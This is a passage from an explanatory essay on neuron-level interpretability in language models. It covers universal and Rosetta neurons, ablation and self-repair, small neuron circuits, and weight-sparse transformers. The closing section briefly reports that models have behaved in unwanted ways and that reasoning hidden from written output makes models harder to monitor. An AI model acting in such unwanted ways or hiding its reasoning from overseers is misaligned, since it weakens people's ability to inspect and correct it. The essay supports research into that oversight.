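Another way to find interpretable neurons is to look for ones that several models learn independently. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 Medium, each with 98,304 neurons, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They ran all five on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one version, found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four.

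Some correlation is likely by chance when there are so many neurons to choose from. They therefore also found the best match among random mixtures of neurons, and calculated the excess correlation

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\rho_m - \bar\rho_m\right),$$

where $\rho_m$ is the correlation with the best-matching neuron in version $m$ and $\bar\rho_m$ is the correlation with the best-matching mixture. They call a neuron universal if this is above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.8 for neurons and 0.2 for mixtures has an excess correlation of 0.6.

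Only 1,253 neurons qualified, or a little over 1%. Most of those the researchers inspected had a clear interpretation. The most common type, found mainly in the first two layers, fires on one word or part of a word. Some of these, called alphabet neurons, activate most strongly on a single letter and less strongly on tokens that begin with that letter. The researchers found universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters.

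GPT-2 Medium has alphabet neurons despite having only about 355 million parameters, so a model does not have to be very large to have neurons for individual characters. But an alphabet neuron responds to its letter outside base64 too, so its activation is not enough to identify the format, unlike that of the neuron for "3" in hexadecimal.

Some letters have several near-duplicate neurons. Gurnee and colleagues compared the weights of such neurons and found very few exact copies. They think near-duplicates may share a common feature but differ on rarer ones, or the model may combine their slightly different estimates to reduce errors. In the first case, a neuron that seems to detect only "q" could also respond to a feature that few samples contain.

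The inputs to a universal neuron's nonlinearity are usually negative but occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a rare feature. For other neurons, the distribution of these inputs looks much more like a bell curve.

The study's results don't clearly show how model size affects the share of universal neurons. In GPT-2 Small, 4.2% of neurons were universal, over three times the share in GPT-2 Medium, which could mean that universal neurons become rarer as models grow. But Pythia-160M has about as many neurons as GPT-2 Small, and only 1.3% of them were universal, so something other than size must also affect the share.

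### Rosetta neurons in larger models

Dravid and colleagues extended this approach to much larger models. Their Rosetta neurons only have to be each other's best match, with no minimum correlation, so the number of Rosetta neurons is not directly comparable with the number of universal neurons.

Models from different families often split the same text into different tokens. Dravid and colleagues therefore treated each stretch of text between boundaries shared by both models as one token, and compared activations over about 10 million such tokens from the Pile. If one tokenizer splits "zfmF" into "zf" and "mF" and another splits it into "zfm" and "F", the only shared boundaries are at the ends, so the method averages each neuron's activation over the whole string. This could hide neurons that respond to particular base64 or hexadecimal fragments, though not a neuron that fires on the whole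 string.

If the exponent is 0.6, the middle of the 0.5 to 0.7 range given earlier, a model with ten times as many neurons has $10^{0.6} \approx 4$ times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to about 40% of what it was in the smaller model.

| Exponent | Rosetta neurons after a tenfold increase in neurons | Share of all neurons, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% |
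| 0.6 | 4.0 times as many | 40% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times as many | 50% |

A larger model also has more potential matches, so Dravid and colleagues repeated the procedure on models with random weights. Two untrained versions of Pythia-410M had 106 matches, compared with 5,178 after training. In untrained models, the number of matches did not increase systematically with size.

This trend describes well-trained models and differs early in training. After 1,000 training steps, the two versions of Pythia-410M had 9,770 Rosetta neurons, almost twice the final number, and across model sizes the count rose slightly faster than the total number of neurons. By 25,000 steps, or about 50 billion tokens, the exponent had settled close to its final value of 0.68.

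Dravid and colleagues also measured how selective the neurons are. For each neuron, they calculated the cosine similarity $c_t$ between the vector the neuron writes and the unembedding vector of every token $t$. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of these values,

$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_t\left(\frac{c_t-\bar c}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3,$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation. A bell curve has an excess kurtosis of 0, and the value is high if a neuron affects a few tokens much more than the rest. The average for Rosetta neurons rose with size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5. In Pythia, the average for other neurons stayed near 0.

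However, this measure is higher for neurons that affect few tokens, even among monosemantic neurons. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a neuron that raises 50 tokens equally and doesn't affect the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 995, compared with about 5 for a base64 neuron that raises 5,000 tokens equally. Splitting a general neuron into specific ones could therefore raise the average even if the general neuron was already monosemantic. The measure also excludes effects through later layers, like those of the German neuron in Pythia-70M.

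Dravid and colleagues also used a measure that does not depend on the output tokens, the kurtosis of each neuron's input just before the nonlinearity. Kurtosis is high when a neuron is rarely but strongly active. In Pythia, it too rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed roughly flat for the others. Because the two measures agree, the trend is less likely to be only a product of how the researchers measured selectivity.

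To measure the shift towards code and mathematics mentioned earlier, they took the 20 pieces of text that most activated each Rosetta neuron, calculated the share from each category, and divided it by that category's share of all tokens. For example, code makes up 12% of tokens, so if 24% of the strongest examples were code, the result would be 2. Random samples of other neurons showed no consistent shift with model size, so the trend is not simply a general property of neurons in larger models.

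### Two JavaScript neurons that looked alike

The JavaScript test described earlier also shows how misleading the strongest activations can be. Dravid and colleagues chose both neurons from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B. A language model had labelled each neuron's 20 strongest examples from the Pile as related to JavaScript. A rater who saw only those examples might have accepted both as JavaScript neurons.

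The table adds the results of two other methods on the same test:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.06 |
| Non-Rosetta JavaScript neuron | 0.09 |
| Statistical filter based on examples of JavaScript | 0.83 |
| Asking Pythia-6.9B to name the language | 0.98 |
| Rosetta JavaScript neuron | 0.98 |

The non-Rosetta neuron responded to a wider range of code, especially PHP, which is also common in web programming. The Rosetta neuron identified JavaScript as well as the whole model did when prompted directly. This is strong evidence that a large model can have a very clean neuron for a narrow kind of text, but it comes from comparing only one neuron of each type.

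### How the results could fit together

A larger model can have more clean neurons even if a randomly chosen neuron is less likely to be one of them. Suppose a human rater accepts 90% of Rosetta neurons and 30% of other neurons, and the number of Rosetta neurons grows with an exponent of 0.6:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rosetta neurons | 5,000 | about 20,000 |
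| Rosetta share | 5% | 2% |
| Expected Rosetta neurons in a random sample of 60 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Share of all neurons that the rater accepts | 33% | 31% |

The number of Rosetta neurons quadruples, but the rater would hardly notice a difference. This fits the nearly constant ratings that Elhage and colleagues found in ordinary models.

The drop in Rosetta neurons from 5% to 2% of the total is too small to explain the sharp fall in GPT-4's explanation scores. The scores of the other neurons, or of the Rosetta neurons themselves, must also fall. The other neurons might become more polysemantic, or explanations might become too broad for increasingly specific neurons. Dravid and colleagues have some evidence that other neurons become more polysemantic, but only from image models. GPT-5.4 judged fewer non-Rosetta neurons to have a single meaning as those models grew.

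The example also shows that most of the neurons the rater accepts are not Rosetta neurons. The same must be true of the real ratings if Rosetta neurons were as rare in those models. Some of the accepted neurons may be easy to interpret without a match in another model. Others may only look interpretable, like the second JavaScript neuron.

Rosetta neurons are few, but they seem to matter for a model's predictions. Dravid and colleagues ablated 2,672 of them in Pythia-160M, about 7% of the model's neurons. This damaged its predictions much more than ablating the same number of other neurons from the same layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) also found that ablating universal neurons significantly worsened predictions. Neither result shows whether these neurons become more or less important in much larger models.

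The main objection to using Rosetta neurons as evidence is that the matching favours clean neurons from the start. In the mathematical model that Dravid and colleagues propose, two neurons for the same feature with the same isolation score $s$ have a correlation of

$$\frac{s}{1+s}.$$

If hexadecimal text contributes four times as much variance to each neuron as everything else, the correlation between them is 0.8. If it contributes a quarter as much, the correlation is 0.2, and each neuron is likely to have a better match elsewhere. Rosetta neurons are therefore to be expected to be more selective than other neurons. The increase in their selectivity with model size is more informative, but it could also come partly from the matching, because a larger model has more candidate neurons and a moderately selective one may be less likely to be another neuron's best match.

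The matching can also miss clean neurons. If a model has two near-duplicate neurons for a letter, only one can be the best match of a neuron in the other model. If one model has a general hexadecimal neuron and the other has 16 neurons for single characters, at most one of the 16 can match it. Dravid and colleagues found similar exponents when they relaxed the rule to allow more matches, so the trend with size does not seem to depend on this limit.

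Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic also depends on how finely features are defined. Dravid and colleagues point out that a neuron for cats and dogs has one meaning if the feature is "mammal" and two if each species is a separate feature. Similarly, a general hexadecimal neuron is monosemantic if hexadecimal is one feature, but not if each character is a separate feature. To compare such neurons across model sizes, researchers would have to choose a level of detail first and then test the same categories in every model.

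## Does one neuron still explain behaviour in a large model?

Someone who says that a neuron explains how a model handles base64 could mean four different things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The neuron detects base64 | Its activation separates base64 from other text |
| It fires on nothing else | Nearly all its activations in a broad sample of text, including weak ones, are on base64 |
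| The model needs it | Ablating it worsens predictions on base64 |
| It is enough to control the behaviour | Changing its activation alone makes the model start or stop writing base64 |

A neuron can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, many neurons in Pythia-70M detected German well at some point in training, but ablating most of them had no noticeable effect. No one appears to have run all four tests on a base64 or hexadecimal neuron in a large model, so the evidence here comes from French text, JavaScript, grammar, facts and quotation marks.

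### Detection

There is good evidence that single neurons can detect specific kinds of text. The JavaScript neuron in Pythia-6.9B identified JavaScript just as well as the whole model did when prompted, and Gurnee and colleagues found accurate single neurons for several languages and kinds of document.

A neuron can score highly for one kind of text and still respond to others. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which rarely appear in a random sample of non-title text.

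Suppose a body of text has 5,000 title tokens, 6,000 heading tokens and about 6 million others, and a neuron fires on every title and heading token but no others. A test set with 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 random other tokens will contain about one heading token, so the neuron's precision on it is about 99.9%. In the full text, its precision is 5,000/11,000, or 45%. A base64 neuron that also fires on password hashes could get a near-perfect score in the same way.

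### Exclusiveness

It is hard to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues studied also fires on French names in non-French text, while many of their programming-language neurons do not fire on code comments. One could call these exceptions, or say that the true features differ slightly from "French" and "code". Ruling out a rare second meaning would require searching billions of tokens.

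Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, avoid this search by looking at a neuron's weights instead of its activations. They use a kurtosis measure like that of Dravid and colleagues, and expect it to be high for a vector that represents one narrow concept and lower for one that mixes several.

Their method, called ROTATE, starts with a neuron's weight vector $w$ and looks for a nearby vector $v$ with higher kurtosis. It minimises

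$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v),$$

where $z$ is $v$ multiplied by the unembedding matrix, which gives one value per token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between high kurtosis and staying close to $w$. The method then masks the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, so that it finds a different vector each time. Avrahamy and colleagues call these vectors vocabulary channels.

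The method was tested on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model described each channel from its top tokens and some text that matched it, then wrote 40 passages that fitted the description and 40 that did not. For 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the layer, the neuron activated significantly more on the passages that fitted. For channels taken at random from other neurons, the figure was 17% to 25%.

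In another test, a language model read text that strongly activated a neuron and had to pick the matching channel description from five options. It chose correctly 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The channels therefore explain much of what activates these neurons, but a large share of them failed the first test.

Avrahamy and colleagues extract 50 channels from every weight vector, a number they fixed in advance because it was enough to rebuild most of the vector. Several channels can also belong to the same concept. The study therefore does not measure how many meanings a neuron has.

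Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B illustrates the difficulty of counting. Because the model uses a gated activation function, the neuron's activation can be positive or negative:

| | Positive activation | Negative activation |
|---|---|---|
| Text that triggers it | Comparison operators in code, statements about plus and minus | "it wasn't until 1817", "for many years" |
| Tokens it promotes | "negative", "positive", dashes, closing brackets | "until" in several languages, "wait", "wasn't" |

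This could count as two meanings, one for each sign. It could also count as more than two, since closing brackets have little to do with the word "negative", or as one loose theme of negation. A neuron in a gated model could likewise respond to base64 with positive activations and to something unrelated with negative ones, so one would have to check both signs.

Removing a channel from the weights had a selective effect. Removing an input channel reduced the neuron's activation to almost zero on the text matched to that channel and left it nearly the same on other text. This is partly because the method matches each piece of text to the channel closest to it in direction. The result for output channels is more informative. When the researchers removed one and had the model decode the neuron's output vector into words, the channel's own tokens appeared 87% to 90% less often, while removing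 a different channel made them slightly more frequent.

One of the paper's checks could count against the method. For a sample of 20 neurons, the channels' top tokens had a median rank of 122,302 among the 256,000 tokens in the original neuron's list, close to the median of about 128,000 expected for tokens picked at random. Avrahamy and colleagues take these ranks to mean that the channels reveal tokens the ordinary list misses, but the ranks alone give little reason to link these tokens to the neuron. The case for the channels depends on the tests of behaviour. The method also cannot find meanings that do not correspond to tokens, such as position in the text.

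Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge exclusiveness differently, by what a neuron adds to the model's output on a given occasion. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns the Gospel writer. This neuron has two unrelated meanings if judged by what activates it, but only one if judged by its output.

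This finding is compatible with Avrahamy and colleagues' point that a neuron promotes all its output channels whenever it fires, provided the concepts it promotes with a given sign are usually related, as "until" and "wait" are. Similarly, a neuron that fired on both base64 and password hashes would have a single function if it raised the scores of mixed-case fragments in both.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes that most neurons can now be understood in models with up to trillions of parameters. The essay reports that changing the architecture of InceptionV1, an early image model, raised the share of interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99% to 100%, with the same model size and training data. This suggests that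 a model's design can matter more than its size, at least in image models. Cammarata presents the broader claim as a working hypothesis.

### Does the model need the neuron?

Gurnee and colleagues tested how much a single neuron affects a model's loss by ablating it. In Pythia-70M, ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and hardly affected other languages. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

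One explanation is that the larger model spreads the same job over more neurons. If 40 neurons shared the job equally and their effects added up, ablating one would cause a fortieth of the damage, or 0.2%. The total number of neurons grew by almost the same factor:

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-6.9B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss on French | 8% | 0.2% | 40 times smaller |
| Neurons | 12,288 | 524,288 | 43 times as many |
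| Neurons per layer | 2,048 | 16,384 | 8 times as many |
| Layers | 6 | 32 | 5 times as many |
| Parameters | 70 million | 6.9 billion | 99 times as many |

The match between 40 and 43 is weak evidence, because any two points fit a straight line and several other quantities grew at the same time. The figures are also rounded. If the true effects were between 7.5% and 8.5% in the small model and between 0.15% and 0.25% in the large one, their ratio could be anywhere from 30 to 57.

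Percentages also complicate the comparison because the larger model starts with a lower loss. If the loss on French were 4 bits per token in the small model and 2 bits in the large one, the ablation would add 0.32 bits in the small model and 0.004 bits in the large one, an 80-fold difference.

The way the researchers chose the neurons also matters. A probe finds the neuron that best detects French, which may not be the one that contributes most to predicting it. With half a million neurons to choose from, the best detector could be one that the model barely uses. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their probes can miss important neurons that carry the same information as one already selected. Finding them all would require repeatedly removing the best neuron and retraining the probe.

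Even if several neurons have the same function, the effects of ablating each one separately may not add up to the effect of ablating them all. Suppose two French neurons each have an activation of 1, and a later part of the model responds whenever their sum is at least 1. Ablating either neuron changes nothing, but ablating both stops the response. If the threshold is 2, ablating either one stops it. A small effect from ablating one neuron therefore doesn't tell us how many neurons are in the group.

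### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate a neuron's contribution when later layers compensate for some of the damage, which researchers call self-repair.

A backup neuron is one way this could happen. Suppose a later neuron has the activation ReLU$(f - a)$, where $f$ measures how French the preceding tokens are and $a$ is the activation of the first French neuron. If $f$ and $a$ are both 1, the later neuron's activation is 0. Ablating the first neuron sets $a$ to 0, which raises the later neuron's activation to 1, so the later neuron can write the missing signal.

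The final normalisation can produce a similar effect without any backup neuron, because it scales up what remains when one part of the residual stream shrinks. Suppose the residual stream is (4, 3), where the first number supports French tokens and the French neuron contributes 2 of the 4. The model divides the vector by its length, 5, so the support for French is 0.8. Without the neuron, the vector is (2, 3) and its length is about 3.6. The support is then about 0.55, instead of the 0.4 it would be if the model still divided by 5.

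The 0.2% figure is a valid measure of whether the model can do without the neuron, since self-repair is part of how it would do so. But it could be far too low as a measure of how much the neuron contributes when the model is intact. Pythia-6.9B has many more layers than Pythia-70M, so it has more opportunities for repair, which could explain part of the 40-fold difference.

Gurnee and colleagues report only the total effect. Splitting it into direct and indirect effects, as Quirke and colleagues did for the German neuron, would help detect self-repair. The direct effect is measured with later layers held at their values from the normal run, so they cannot compensate for the change to the neuron. A large direct effect combined with a small total effect would therefore suggest self-repair. A small direct effect would be harder to interpret, because the neuron might act mostly through later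 layers.

Ablating groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more French neurons in all seven Pythia models would also help. If the job is spread out, the number of neurons needed to raise the loss by 8% should grow steadily with model size. Comparing these groups with equally active random neurons would show how much of the damage comes from losing the French signal.

Newer evidence on other features also points to groups of neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a Goodfire study of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most active neurons are therefore not needed on a given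 token, but the remaining 8% would still be about 42,000 neurons in a model with as many as Pythia-6.9B.

### Control by small groups of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest group of neurons that could account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Some examples put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have".

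For each example, they measured the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. Call this difference $m$. They then kept a chosen set of neurons working and held all other neurons at their average activations. Faithfulness is the share of the original difference that survives:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

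Here "nothing" means every neuron is held at its average. Completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, if the difference is 4 for the whole model, 3.6 for the circuit alone, 0.2 for the model without the circuit, and 0 for "nothing", faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05. Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is enough on its own, and completeness tests whether the model needs it.

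Testing every possible group would take far too long, so Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons with an estimate called an attribution score. In the simplest version, they took the change in a neuron's activation between "The parents" and "The parent" and multiplied it by the gradient, which is how quickly $m$ changes with that activation:

$$\text{score} = \Delta v \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

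The gradient can be misleading in a deep model because it describes only very small changes. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations. Arora and colleagues got better results from a method called RelP, which needs only one step. It treats the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of each activation function as constants, so the rest of the calculation becomes almost linear.

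The gated MLP layers need one more correction because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If these are $3x$ and $2x$, the output is $6x^2$ and its gradient is $12x$. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives $12x^2$, twice the output, so RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication.

With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. A neuron that appears at two token positions counts twice, so the number of distinct neurons could be lower. The attention layers kept working throughout, so these neurons are not the whole mechanism.

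The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made from SAE latents. Many earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to the baseline, which was the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, where the contributions of all its neurons have been added together. Circuits made from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from those coordinates. The results were similar in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Using neurons also avoids the SAE's reconstruction errors and problems such as absorption.

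A small set of neurons can still have complicated connections. When the researchers also traced the links between neurons, they needed about 100,000 links to exceed 80% faithfulness. They say a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They then studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, 257 neurons had high attribution scores. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Steering could change the model's top answer for every group except "state", even though the neurons in that group had clear descriptions and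 high scores.

Steering a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 questions of this kind. This is good evidence that one neuron can control part of a behaviour in a model with 8 billion parameters. But the researchers chose this neuron because it had the highest attribution score in its group, so it is unlikely to be typical. It affects what kind of answer the model gives, while other neurons help determine which city is correct. Similarly, a late neuron could make the model write base64 without being able to encode anything itself.

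Other evidence also favours groups of neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* describes a method for finding sets of neurons that are active together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these sets steered the model better than SAE latents did, and related features shared some combinations of neurons.

### Training a model to have simpler circuits

Ordinary training can spread a job over hundreds of neurons, but training can be changed to discourage this. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few incoming and outgoing connections. This constraint favours representing a concept with as few neurons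 as possible.

For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss low. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

One task was to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has only 12 nodes (such as neurons and attention channels) and 9 connections. It includes two neurons in the first MLP layer:

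| Opening mark | Neuron 985 | Neuron 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Double quote | Positive | Positive |
| Single quote | Positive | Negative |

At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the signal from neuron 985 to find the opening mark. It then copies the signal from neuron 460, whose sign determines which mark the model writes. Neuron 985 detects both members of the very small family of quotation marks in this setting, but it cannot explain the behaviour alone because it does not distinguish between them.

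Gao and colleagues checked what these parts do outside the task. Some responded to exactly one feature across all the training data, but others did not.

Understanding a second circuit made it possible to predict some of the model's mistakes. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model uses an attention head that averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. If two open brackets each contribute 1, the average is 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.05 after 40. Long lists should therefore make the model fail to recognise that it is inside a nested list, and tests confirmed that they do. They also caused this mistake in ordinary models with similar abilities.

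*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time. This was not true of Pythia-70M, an ordinary model used for comparison. The individual weights of a small model are therefore not necessarily easy to understand.

When Gao and colleagues made a weight-sparse model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both its performance and its interpretability improved. However, they could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models with similar abilities, and they do not expect the method to produce a frontier model.

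They also tried to explain an ordinary four-layer model by training a four-layer sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of the ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change through a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quote after a string that began with a double one. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. Both models were small, so it is unclear whether this would work on a model with billions of parameters.

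### Changing priorities

Some of the largest interpretability teams now put less effort into complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose researchers produced much of the early work on base64 and hexadecimal neurons.

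Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Lindsey writes that the team now focuses more on work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output may reveal less about how they reached an answer. Another is that models have behaved in unwanted ways, and the team needs to investigate why.

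These uses need different kinds of evidence about a model's components. Monitoring a model may require only a reliable detector with few false alarms, even if ablating it would change nothing. To find the cause of a particular action, researchers need to know what the model would have done without the component, and shared jobs and self-repair make that hard to determine.
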